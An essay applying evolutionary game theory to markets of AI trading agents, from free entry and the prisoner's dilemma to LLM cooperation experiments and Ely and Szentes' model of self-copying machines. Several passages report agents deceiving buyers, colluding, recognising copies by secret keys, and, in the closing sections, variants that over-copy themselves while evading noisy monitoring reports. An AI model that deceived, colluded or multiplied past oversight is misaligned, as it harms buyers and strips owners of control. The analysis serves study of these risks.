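But owners can't observe long-run growth, so they have to go by recent results. Hirshleifer, Lo and Zhang (2023), in *Social Contagion and the Survival of Diverse Investment Styles*, model investors who are more likely to pass on their ideas after a high payoff, and find that different styles can still coexist in the long run. Something similar could happen among agents that sell laptops. Those that reinvest most hold the most laptops, so their recent results are worst just after laptop prices fall, and owners who enter the market then may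 copy agents that pay out more.

### Newcomers who arrive with nothing

Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) show in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that newcomers can change who owns capital even if they bring none. In their model, households live forever and differ in patience, as in Ramsey's conjecture, but new households keep arriving without wealth, and existing ones ignore them when deciding how much to save.

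The result holds if capital and labour are substitutes in production and if γ, which describes how fast an extra dollar loses value as consumption rises, is constant. The economy then has exactly one stationary equilibrium in per-head terms. Depending on the economy, either the most patient households own all the capital, as Ramsey expected, or less patient ones own some too.

The likely reason is that newcomers keep capital scarce. In Becker's economy, the return on capital ends up so low that only the most patient household holds any. If workers without machines keep arriving, the return can stay higher. If it stays at 6%, households with time-preference rates of 3% and 5% will both save.

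Bouché and Pakhnin also find that a wage tax, a capital subsidy or public debt can shift the economy from Ramsey's outcome to the shared one. The subsidy result is surprising given that Trammell and Patel propose taxing capital, although their tax would fall most heavily on the largest owners. A subsidy raises the return for everyone who saves, which can make saving worthwhile for people who would otherwise spend everything.

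Newcomers without wealth would have no effect in the replicator equation, because m would be zero. They matter in Bouché and Pakhnin's model because they can save out of wages. A laptop agent's owner may earn wages but the agent doesn't, so the result is more encouraging for people who want to become owners than for agents that start with nothing. The result would also be much weaker if automation eliminated wages.

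### Heirs and replacement models

Turnover can also happen without any new money. In the model of Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, each person has the same chance d of dying in every period. An heir inherits the whole fortune but not the parent's patience, which comes from a new random draw. With a return of r after wear and tear, people build up wealth if their discount factor is at least

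1/((1 + r)(1 − d)),

and run it down otherwise. For a 4% return and a 2% chance of death, the threshold is about 0.981. If the chance of death falls to 1%, the threshold drops to 0.971, and more people accumulate.

As long as some people are above the threshold and others below it, wealth stays spread among people of differing patience. Andolfatto and Redekop prove that, for given wages and returns, the economy approaches the same distribution of wealth wherever it starts. Patient people are richer on average, but a fortune eventually passes to an heir who spends it.

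The equivalent for AI agents is an owner who replaces an agent and leaves its money in the account. An agent with a fixed payout rule doesn't save less because its owner may replace it, so the threshold doesn't apply, but the reshuffling does, with the replacement rate taking the place of m in the equation. Suppose owners toss a coin to choose between the two kinds of laptop agent, whose capital grew by 1% and 4% a month, whenever they replace one. The high reinvestors' share of the wealth then settles at 64% if agents last 20 months on average, and at 86% if they last 100 months. Moving to a new model doesn't shift wealth between the two kinds if the owner copies the old payout setting.

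Condie and Phillips (2016), in *Can irrational investors survive in the long run?*, find that whether investors with wrong beliefs survive also depends on inheritance. If children always have their parents' type, these investors lose their share of the wealth over time, as in models where everyone lives forever. If even a small fraction of children differ from their parents, investors with wrong beliefs always keep a lasting share, though it may be tiny. For example, if the stronger type's wealth grows five percentage points faster and 0.1% of it passes to the weaker type each period, the weaker type keeps only 2% of the total.

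*Young, Old, Conservative, and Bold* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2010) models two types of people who differ in how willing they are to take risks, so their wealth grows at different average rates. About 2% of people die each year, and an equal number are born with no financial wealth but with the same earning power whatever their type. Neither type can disappear, because even when one owns almost everything, births keep adding members of the other who earn and save.

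They match their numbers to American data, with 88% of income coming from earnings and 12% from capital. Newcomers would make less difference in an economy where most income came from capital.

### How free entry removes profits

Owners start more agents when there is more money to make, so entry rates aren't fixed. In Hopenhayn's model, a new firm pays an entry cost it can't recover and only then finds out how productive it is. Its productivity later changes at random, and it closes when its prospects no longer justify its running costs. New firms keep entering until their expected profits, discounted to the present, equal the entry cost. The industry can then stay the same size while individual firms grow, shrink and close, with newcomers replacing those that close.

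Suppose a laptop agent needs $10,000 of working capital and costs another $3,000 to set up. One new agent in four trades well. Owners shut the others down at once and get the working capital back, but not the $3,000. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, an owner wants a normal return of about $100 a month on the $10,000, and each additional dollar a month is worth about $100 today.

If a good agent earns $500 a month, it is worth $40,000 more than its capital. A newcomer has a one-in-four chance of being good, so an owner who spends $3,000 to enter can expect $10,000 in return. More owners therefore start agents, which bid up the price of used laptops until a good agent earns $220 a month. A good agent is then worth only $12,000 more than its capital, and a one-in-four chance of that is worth the $3,000 it costs to enter. The average newcomer now earns only the normal return, although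 good agents still earn more.

Free entry therefore shrinks the advantage of reinvestment as well as bringing in new money. At a return of 5% a month, an agent that keeps 80% of its profit grows three percentage points faster each month than one that keeps 20%, but at 2.2% the difference is only 1.3 points. If newcomers bring in 1.5% of the market's wealth each month, all of it held by agents that keep 20%, the high reinvestors' share of wealth would settle at half when the return is 5%, but dwindle towards zero when it is 2.2%.

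Free entry weakens selection for reinvestment, but it makes it harder for restrained agents to survive wherever capture is profitable and easy to copy. Suppose an agent that hides worn batteries earns $100 a month more than an equally skilled honest one, and newcomers can copy it. Newcomers then enter until the dishonest agent earns $220 a month and the honest one earns $120. A newcomer who plans to trade honestly can expect about $500 in return for the $3,000 cost of entering, so nobody who cares only about profit will try. Existing honest agents can stay in business because their owners have already paid the entry cost, but when they close, dishonest agents replace them.

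### What keeps newcomers out

A high entry cost protects whoever is already in the market. If setting up a laptop agent cost $30,000 instead of $3,000, a good agent could earn $1,300 a month before newcomers would expect to break even by entering. Economies of scale have the same effect. A developer that spreads its training cost over millions of users can charge a price that would bankrupt a newcomer with a thousand users.

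Experience can close a market to new firms even when entry is free at the start. *The Learning Curve in a Competitive Industry* (Petrakis, Rasmusen and Roy, 1996) models firms whose costs fall as they gain experience. Profits over a firm's whole life are zero, but mature firms earn a return on what they have learned. If each firm's costs also rise more and more steeply as it increases output, no firm can profitably enter after the industry begins. A latecomer would have high costs while it learned, and would have to sell at prices that experienced competitors had already driven down, so m can fall to zero without any firm excluding others.

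Exclusive data can work in a similar way. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that training directly on user feedback may give developers of closed models an advantage. A newcomer has no such feedback until it attracts users, which it may struggle to do without a good model.

If there are only enough chips to run a certain number of agents, new competitors can't simply add more. They bid up the price of computing time until agents' owners earn only a normal return, as they would under free entry. The owners of the chips collect the extra profit that agents used to earn, and can reinvest it. The market for agents could therefore be fiercely competitive while chip owners steadily accumulate resources.

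### How quickly AI developers catch up

Competitors can also remove a leading developer's advantage by matching its model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long this takes for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each one, he counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of benchmark results. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Amazon Ergo was 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on November 4, 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on December 3, when the lag had grown to 93 days. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

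Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the lag on secret questions may be closer to how long owners wait for an equally useful model.

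Whether the same developer is ahead after each round of new models matters more than how long its rivals lag. Suppose a better model makes an agent's wealth grow five percentage points a month faster than its rivals', and the rivals get an equally good model after three months. The agent's wealth relative to theirs rises by 16%, then stops. But if the same agent always gets the next model three months early, the advantage never ends, and a type that starts with 1% of the wealth owns half in less than eight years.

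The evidence favours the leaders. According to Mozilla, the gap resets with every release cycle, and Interconnects describes open models as perpetually catching up because the best closed ones keep making more valuable tasks possible. In Raschka's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 were the first to reach the scores that Ergo and Kimi later matched, and Fable 5.2 led by December. Other developers may have been ahead at times in between, but imitation doesn't seem to erase every lead quickly. But owners who don't need the best model can often use a cheaper open one, which limits what the leaders can charge for ordinary work.

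Anyone can start an agent on a laptop in minutes, so m could be very high. But Interconnects counts only about four substantial providers of closed models, and thousands of new agents may run on the same few systems. If those systems bargain hard by default, most newcomers will too, and q will be close to x however many owners enter. Owners can retrain open-weight models, which makes more variety possible, but most will probably use them unchanged.

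Each owner sets their own payout rule, so newcomers who need income every month will choose high payouts whichever model they use. Entry is therefore more likely to limit reinvestment than to limit hard bargaining.

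## Do repeated dealings reward taking or restraint?

Hard bargaining can limit itself even when new competitors don't limit it, as in the earlier example where takers stopped spreading at two-thirds of the population. Biologists study this effect with the hawk-dove game, in which two agents want the same prize, worth 2. A dove shares the prize with another dove but gives it up if the other agent fights. A hawk always fights. It takes the whole prize from a dove, but when two hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other suffers damage worth 5. Each is equally likely to win, so a hawk earns (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5 on average from such a fight.

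If a fraction h of the agents are hawks and agents meet at random, a hawk earns 2(1 − h) − 1.5h = 2 − 3.5h on average, and a dove earns 1 − h. These are equal when h = 0.4. Hawks earn more than doves when h is below 0.4 and less when it is above, so under the replicator equation any mixed population moves to 40% hawks. Everyone then earns 0.6 on average, compared with 1 in a population of only doves.

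The stable share of hawks equals the value of the prize divided by the harm from losing a fight. With a prize of 2, reducing the harm from 5 to 2.5 raises the share from 40% to 80%. If the harm is no greater than the prize, hawks take over. An animal can die of its wounds, whereas an AI agent that loses a bidding war has mostly lost time and computing power. Losing may therefore often do AI agents so little harm that hawks displace doves, unless courts or marketplaces increase that harm.

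### Meeting the same partner again

In the hawk-dove game, agents meet as strangers, but agents that keep dealing with the same partner can make future business depend on past conduct. The standard model of this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every deal, each agent chooses to cooperate or take. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both take. If only one takes, it earns 5 and its partner earns nothing. In a single deal, taking earns more whatever the partner does.

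Now suppose that after each deal there is a chance δ that the same two agents will meet again. Roemheld (2013), in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief Zero Determinant strategies in iterated 2x2 games*, explains how a strategy called grim trigger can then deter taking. It cooperates until its partner takes once, and from then on it always takes. An agent that always cooperates with such a partner can expect to earn

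3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that takes from the start earns 5 once and 1 in every later deal, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating earns at least as much if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which holds when δ is at least one half.

| Chance of meeting again | Earned by cooperating with a retaliator | Earned by taking from a retaliator | Share of retaliators needed to spread among takers |
|---|---|---|---|
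| 40% | 5.0 | 5.7 | they cannot |
| 60% | 7.5 | 6.5 | 50% |
| 80% | 15 | 9 | 14% |
| 90% | 30 | 14 | 6% |
| 99% | 300 | 104 | 0.5% |

The last column matters because a population of takers is also stable. A lone retaliator among takers earns nothing in its first deal with each partner and 1 point in each later deal, so it always ends up one point behind. It needs enough partners like itself to make up the loss. Repeated dealings therefore protect restraint only where it is already fairly common.

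The required chance of meeting again also rises with the gain from taking. If taking from a cooperative partner earned 11 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 80%. An agent that sells single laptops honestly might still keep the money and deliver nothing when a buyer pays in advance for two hundred.

Retaliation works only if agents can recognise their partners, remember what they did, and stop them from coming back cheaply under a new name. Software can keep perfect records, but an owner can open a new seller account for an agent in minutes. If agents trust strangers at first and a new account costs less than the 2 points gained by taking, an agent gains by taking every time and changing its name.

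Mistakes can also set off permanent retaliation. If each of two agents wrongly takes in 1% of its deals, they have only a 13% chance of getting through 100 deals without triggering it. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move, is more forgiving, and it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's two computer tournaments. But a single mistaken move can still set off a series of reprisals, according to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of environment.

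A peaceful population can also become vulnerable to takers through random drift. While nobody takes, agents that never retaliate earn as much as those that would, so their share can rise by luck. If the chance of meeting again is 90%, takers can spread once more than 44% of the population never retaliates.

### Extortion

An agent can also exploit a partner without giving it a reason to stop cooperating. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) discovered strategies guaranteeing that a player's surplus is a fixed multiple of its partner's. A player's surplus is what it earns above the 1 point per deal that both would get by always taking.

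An extortioner that demands three times its partner's surplus only needs to remember the last deal. To set its chance of cooperating next time, it starts with 1 if it cooperated in that deal, or 0 if it didn't. It then subtracts three times its partner's surplus in that deal from its own, divides the result by 26, and adds this to the starting number.

| Last deal | Own surplus minus three times partner's | Chance of cooperating next time |
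|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 27% |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0% |

In a long series of deals, these adjustments must average zero, because otherwise the extortioner's chance of cooperating would eventually rise above 1 or fall below 0. The extortioner's average surplus is therefore three times its partner's, whatever the partner does. (Any divisor of 13 or more would also work.)

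The partner can only raise its earnings by raising the extortioner's even more. Its best response is to cooperate every time, which earns it 1.91 per deal while the extortioner earns 3.73. Press and Dyson also simulated a partner that kept making small changes to its strategy to improve its score, against an extortioner that demanded five times the partner's surplus. In all ten runs the partner ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 per deal while the extortioner earned 3.94. An owner who tunes a purchasing agent purely to increase its profit could end up in the partner's position.

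A partner that understands it is being extorted can refuse to cooperate, which costs both sides money, and hope that the extortioner settles for less. But this fails if the extortioner's strategy is fixed and its owner has, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch". An AI agent whose owner never checks its settings would fit that description.

An extortioner never earns less than its partner. Extortion still spreads poorly because two extortioners hold each other to zero surplus, so the strategy does worse as it becomes more common. Among agents that always cooperate, extortioners with a factor of three would stop spreading at 44% of the population, for much the same reason that hawks stop at 40%.

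Even this mixture doesn't last once other strategies are available. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) studies a version of the game in which cooperating costs a fixed amount and gives the partner a larger one. A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift cooperates only if both agents made the same choice last time. In direct competition, it always earns more than a threefold extortioner if the population has more than four members. In simulations that included every strategy based only on the previous deal, selection favoured extortioners only in populations of about ten or fewer.

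In larger populations, extortion can help cooperation develop. Extortioners do as well as takers in a population of takers, so they can multiply by chance. They also reward partners that cooperate. Once takers are rare, more cooperative strategies displace the extortioners. In *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) likewise describe extortion as a "Trojan horse" for cooperation when agents deal only with their neighbours.

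Hilbe and colleagues found an exception when the two sides of each deal come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, so that extortioners never deal with each other. The side that adapts more slowly can then extort the other, and in one simulation it received more than 90% of the surplus on average. It has to keep extorting even though, once its partners always cooperate, it could earn more in the short run by always taking.

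Of the models of repeated dealing, this one gives the best reason to expect one party in a large market to take most of the gains. If a marketplace keeps its terms fixed for years while thousands of owners retune their selling agents every week, the agents adapt to those terms and the marketplace keeps most of the gains. But partners in the model cannot go elsewhere, and sellers who can move to another marketplace have a better option than accepting 1.91 per deal.

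Extortioners could also avoid hurting one another by exploiting only agents that lack a shared identifying mark. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, expect this advantage to be short-lived because opponents will evolve ways to counteract this recognition. The advantage might last longer among AI agents, since copies of one agent could identify themselves with a secret cryptographic key, which is much harder to fake than an animal's markings.

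### Getting ahead of a rival

Extortion does well in very small populations because an agent gains almost as much from a rival's loss as from its own profit. An agent with a single rival can gain share even by harming itself, if it harms the rival more. Schaffer (1989) showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that firms with market power can outlast profit maximisers in this way, contrary to what Milton Friedman had argued.

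Suppose two agents sell all the laptops in a small town, and the profit on each laptop is $120 minus $1 for every laptop the two sell that month. If each sells 40, they make $40 per laptop and earn $1,600 apiece. Neither can earn more by changing only its own sales. If one raises its sales to 60, the profit per laptop falls to $20. That agent then earns $1,200, which is $400 less than before, and its rival earns $800, which is $800 less.

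An owner who compares this month's profit with last month's will cut sales back to 40, but one who copies whichever agent earned more will choose 60. Both agents then sell 60 and the margin disappears, so neither makes a profit. If one returns to 40, it earns $800 while its rival earns $1,200, so nobody copies it.

In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Vega-Redondo (1997) models firms with identical costs that copy whichever firm was most profitable in the last round and occasionally make mistakes. He proves that as the mistakes become rarer, the market spends almost all its time at the output where price equals cost. Whenever price is above cost, the larger firm earns more, so imitation keeps pushing output up.

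Here the agents' aggression towards each other benefits buyers, who pay $40 less per laptop, but other contests have no such benefit. Schipper (2004), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to games in which players draw on a common resource, make demands on a shared sum or spend money to win a prize. Suppose two agents compete for a favour worth $1,000, such as the top place in a shop's search results, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending on lobbying. If each maximises its own profit, it spends $250 and can expect to earn $250. If one agent raises its spending to $400, its expected profit falls to $215, but its rival's falls further, to $135. If owners copy the agent that is ahead, spending rises to $500 each, which wastes the entire value of the prize.

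Whether restraint or aggression spreads depends on which agents owners compare. In a town like the one above, with two laptop agents, a restrained agent sells 40 and earns $1,600 against a restrained rival or $800 against an aggressive one. An aggressive agent sells 60 and earns $1,200 against a restrained rival or nothing against an aggressive one. If there were a thousand such towns, restraint would spread if owners copied the agents that earn most across all the towns, but aggression would spread if each owner looked only at the rival in the same town.

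Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, found the same contrast. Strategies that hurt their user but hurt a rival more cannot evolve under the standard replicator equation, but they evolve readily when selection depends on local outcomes. Owners who share their results online should therefore be less likely to copy destructive tactics than owners who watch only their nearest competitor.

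*A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win-win outcomes* (Frey and Atkisson, 2019) models agents that can gradually change the rules of the game they play. About a quarter of the two-player games in the model are win-win, meaning both players like the same outcome best. Half of the games that agents settled on were win-win when they cared only about their own earnings, but none were when they also wanted to earn more than the other player.

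Frey and Atkisson suggest that selection favours more peaceful agents where resources are plentiful, and more combative ones where there is little left to expand into. A growing market for AI services should therefore be more peaceful than one where agents fight over a fixed supply of chips. But self-interest produces fair rules much less often as more players join. Fewer than one in a billion six-player games are win-win.

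### How duopolists learn to collude

Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) showed in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that Vega-Redondo's theorem fails if firms' costs differ even slightly. In their laboratory experiments, however, the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well.

A longer experiment gave a very different result. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Daniel Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) had 72 students choose output levels in markets with two or three sellers. The students did not know how profits depended on output, but they saw what everyone in their market had produced and earned. They played 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, with new partners after every 400.

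In the markets with two sellers, price would equal cost if each produced 6 units, and their joint profit would be highest if each produced 0.1, the smallest output allowed. Median output was 4.54 in the first 50 rounds, close to the competitive level, because the students copied whoever earned most. Later they began to match their partner's output instead. Raising output then gained a seller little, because the partner soon did the same, but when both cut output, both earned more. In the last 400 rounds, median output was 0.28, and median profit had almost tripled. Output also fell in markets with three sellers, but it stayed well above the level of full collusion.

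Earlier experiments lasted about 50 rounds, too few to show the change. AI agents can play 1,200 rounds much faster than students, so agents that adjust their behaviour as they play may reach the collusive stage within hours. Agents with fixed settings are more likely to stay competitive if their owners copy the most profitable rival.

Repeated dealings can reward restraint and taking at the same time, because sellers can take more from buyers by each agreeing to sell less. If the two laptop agents each sold 30 laptops instead of 40, they would earn $1,800 apiece, and every buyer would pay $20 more.

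### Language models with reputations

Agents that never meet the same partner twice can still benefit from cooperating if others learn how they behaved. In a standard model of reputation, a donor gives up c so that a recipient gains b, but refuses to help anyone with a bad record. This can keep takers out if qb > c, where q is the chance that donors know a recipient's record. If recipients gain twice what donors give up, q must be more than one half. Donors must also keep refusing to help takers. Donors who help everyone can undermine this, just as agents that never retaliate can undermine grim trigger.

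*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether language models would develop such norms. Twelve agents running on the same model each started with 10 units and played 12 rounds, taking turns as donor and recipient. A recipient received twice what the donor gave up. Donors saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, how much the agent it gave to had given before that, and so on, for up to three steps. The richest half survived to the next generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

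Donations rose over the generations in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best run and fell slightly in GPT-4o's. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved only weakly. Cooperation developed in three of Claude's five runs. First-generation agents in those three gave away between 50% and 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This fits the idea that cooperation needs a minimum number of cooperators to develop, although five runs are too few to estimate that number.

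Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend some of their wealth to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's. The option somewhat raised the average wealth of Claude's agents, which hardly ever used it. Gemini's agents used it in 14% of encounters and became considerably poorer. When donors could see only one step of a recipient's history instead of three, cooperation weakened among Claude's agents and disappeared among Gemini's.

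These models are more than two years old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current agents. The experiment is still useful because the same rules produced generosity with one model and mistrust with another. Agents survived by being richer than others in a group of twelve, which should favour taking, but in six generations of Claude's best run the more generous agents survived.

### Agents that read each other's code

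Later experiments have studied how deception evolves and how cheating spreads among agents. One went beyond reputation by letting agents read each other's strategies. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the open-weight model Kimi K2 write programs to play for it. Each program could read its opponent's code before choosing a move, and the agents could rewrite their programs after every ten-round game.

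Each agent received one of three instructions. Payoff-maximising agents were told to earn as much as possible. Cooperative agents had the same aim but were told not to deceive or exploit anyone, and deceptive agents were allowed to mislead their opponents where it helped. Pairs of agents played the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used above, and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses two points whenever its opponent collects a coin of that colour.

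Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into the replicator equation to see which type of agent would spread. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over whatever the starting mix of types. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting shares.

They think the cooperative agents may have done well in the prisoner's dilemma because strategies like tit-for-tat are effective and easy to program. A good retaliation rule for the Coin Game has to track positions and moves. If this explanation is right, restraint should survive more easily in markets where honest dealing is simple to define and check, such as sales of standard laptops, than in negotiations over a complicated service contract.

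The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents, and they and the payoff-maximising agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. This is somewhat reassuring, but the conditions were unusually favourable to cooperation because every agent could read its opponent's whole program. Publishing a commercial agent's prompt would still leave most of its behaviour hidden in the underlying model. The agents were also instructed to be cooperative, deceptive or payoff-maximising, and none reproduced, so the study is better evidence about which types would spread if they competed than about which would arise.

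### When takers use up what they take

The games so far have fixed payoffs, but takers can exhaust the resource they depend on. For agents that buy laptops, one such resource is the patience of private sellers. An agent that sends hundreds of insultingly low offers may do well while most sellers still answer messages. Once sellers stop answering strangers, an agent with a record of fair offers may do better.

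Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, added a resource of this kind to the replicator equation. Let x be the share of restrained agents and n the state of the resource, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (plentiful). Restrained agents restore the resource θ times as fast as takers run it down, so that

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)].

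In the first example, taking pays more than restraint when the resource is more than half full, and less when it is under half full. Takers spread while the resource is plentiful and deplete it. Restrained agents then spread and the resource recovers, which makes taking profitable again. The cycle repeats, and neither type ever takes over.

The resource ends each cycle where it began, so θx − (1 − x), where x is the share of restrained agents, must average zero over the cycle. The average of x is therefore 1/(1 + θ), which means that faster restoration supports a larger share of takers. If restrained agents restore the resource twice as fast as takers deplete it, a third of the agents are restrained on average, and if they restore it four times as fast, only a fifth are.

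With other payoffs, the swings can grow or die out, depending mostly on how well a restrained agent does against a taker once the resource is depleted. In one of Weitz and colleagues' examples, restraint earns 0.25 more than taking in that situation, and the swings grow until the population spends longer and longer near the extremes. By their criterion, an advantage of more than 0.75 would make the swings die out, and the resource would settle at an intermediate level. If taking still earns more than restraint against a taker when the resource is depleted, the resource collapses for good.

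In this model, the outcome doesn't depend on how quickly agents adapt relative to how quickly the resource changes, so faster AI agents would change only the timing. In a real market, though, a long slump could bankrupt agents with small reserves, whether or not they were restrained. Takers that had saved their earnings from the good period might be among the few left when the resource recovered.

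Recovery is not guaranteed either. In Weitz and colleagues' model, the resource improves whenever enough agents are restrained. But later models cover resources that renew themselves, decay by themselves or have tipping points, according to *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026). Sellers' patience may well have a tipping point. A seller who gives up on private sales and starts trading in old laptops at a shop may never list one again, even if every remaining agent makes fair offers.

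## What happens when AI systems help to make more AI systems?

In the models discussed so far, agents compete for money or goods, and people decide how many agents of each kind to run. AI systems have begun to do some of that work themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which AI agents rewrite their own code, test the new versions and build on the ones that score well. An agent that influences which agents are made next can spread by copying itself, even if it trades no better than its rivals.

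### An economy of machines that build machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, modelled an economy in which firms combine hardware with electricity to produce output. The supply of electricity is fixed. Each unit of output can become either a new machine or a consumption good. Machines last for one period, so some output must go into replacing them.

The software in each machine turns the first h units of output into new machines, where h is a number set in the software, and anything beyond that into consumption goods. Each machine installs its own software on every machine it makes, so the copies have the same h. People control only the electricity, so they can always unplug a machine. The model literally describes robots that build robots, but Ely and Szentes also have in mind AI that helps to train AI.

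Suppose a machine that receives e units of electricity produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output, and the economy has 1,000 units of electricity per period, shared equally among the machines:

| Machines | Output per machine | Total output | Replacement machines | Consumption goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.67 | 1,333 | 500 | 833 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 1.33 | 2,667 | 2,000 | 667 |
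| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

People are best off with 1,000 machines that each have h = 1. Every machine then makes one copy of itself and one consumption good. A machine, a consumption good and a unit of electricity each cost 1, so a firm spends 2 on a machine and its electricity, earns 2 from the copy and the consumption good, and makes no profit beyond the normal return.

Suppose a copying error produces a machine with h = 1.1. With the same electricity, it makes 1.1 copies and 0.9 consumption goods on average. The firm that runs it still earns 2 and has no reason to object, because copies and consumption goods sell for the same price. The variant's numbers grow by 10% a generation, while ordinary machines only replace themselves.

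If the electricity is always divided equally among the machines, copies of a single variant become as numerous as the 1,000 ordinary machines after about 73 generations. By then the 2,000 machines produce only 567 consumption goods. The number of machines eventually approaches 3,000, when each gets just enough electricity to produce one unit of output. People then get no consumption goods, even though the 1,000 ordinary machines are still running, because those machines use their first unit of output to copy themselves and don't have enough electricity to produce a second.

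Free entry doesn't help, because new firms buy the same machines as everyone else.

### When buyers can read the software

If buyers can read a machine's software, machines with different values of h can have different prices. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient economy can then be evolutionarily stable. In their proof, machines with h above 1 sell for nothing. A firm given the variant with h = 1.1 would spend 1 on electricity, sell 0.9 consumption goods and have 1.1 worthless copies. It would lose 0.1, so it would leave the machine unplugged and the variant would die out.

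Transparency makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. Markets also clear if every machine sells for 1, whatever its software. Firms are then indifferent between the variant and an ordinary machine, and the variant spreads even though everybody can see what it does. To prevent this, buyers must recognise excessive self-copying and also refuse to pay for it.

If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity. Ely and Szentes find two kinds of equilibrium, the efficient one and one in which machines make only more machines. Any variant that makes slightly more than one copy of itself can invade the efficient equilibrium. The machines-only equilibrium is stable because no machine gets enough electricity to make more than one copy, and any variant that makes fewer than one dies out.

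In the machines-only equilibrium, machines and electricity are free and firms earn nothing, so firms are indifferent between running their machines and switching them off. Even a small running cost, such as rent for floor space, would give them a reason to switch the machines off. The model is therefore more convincing about the efficient economy's weakness than about where the economy would end up.

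### Why nearly perfect monitoring isn't enough

The main theorem covers partial transparency. Buyers can't read the software, but they see a report of how many copies the seller's machine made. The report equals the true number plus a random error of at most *a* in either direction. In the efficient economy, every machine makes one copy, so every report lies between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*, and a report above 1 + *a* reveals a variant.

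Ely and Szentes consider the worst case for the variant. People destroy all of its copies if the report is too high, and otherwise treat them as ordinary machines. Let G(x) be the probability that the error is no greater than x. The variant's numbers are then multiplied each generation by at least

h × G(1 + a − h),

the number of copies times the chance of escaping detection. If this product exceeds 1 for any h, the efficient economy is unstable.

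For an ordinary machine, with h = 1, the product is exactly 1. Its rate of change as h increases is

G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h),

where g is the density of the error, which measures how likely each size of error is. Ely and Szentes assume that g is continuous, so it must fall to zero at the largest possible error. At h = 1 the rate of change is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, and a slightly higher h raises the product above 1. A tiny excess gives the variant a tiny advantage, but the chance of detection is smaller still.

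The efficient economy is therefore unstable for any nonzero a, however small. The only stable equilibrium is the one in which machines make only machines.

### How fast a variant could spread

The theorem shows that a variant can spread but gives no speed. Suppose the error has a triangular distribution, meaning that its probability falls in a straight line from a peak at zero to nothing at a. A variant that makes 1 + δ copies then gets caught with probability δ²/(2a²), as long as δ is no greater than a. For small a, its growth is roughly

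δ − δ²/(2a²),

which is highest when δ = a² and then equals a²/2. The exact figures are:

| Largest error | Copies made by the fastest-growing variant | Growth per generation | Generations to get from 0.1% of machines to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 10.4% | 70 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.5% | 1,400 |
| 0.01 | 1.0001 | 0.005% | 138,000 |

Making the reports ten times as accurate slows the invasion by a factor of about 100. When the largest error is 0.1, a variant that makes more than about 1.02 copies becomes less common because it gets caught too often. The last column assumes that the variant keeps its early growth rate and that people don't change how they read the reports.

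How long this takes depends on the length of a generation. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* treats one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year, as a generation. At three months each, 1,400 generations would take 350 years. They would take less than four years if a generation were only the time needed to copy some files and start a new agent, say, a day.

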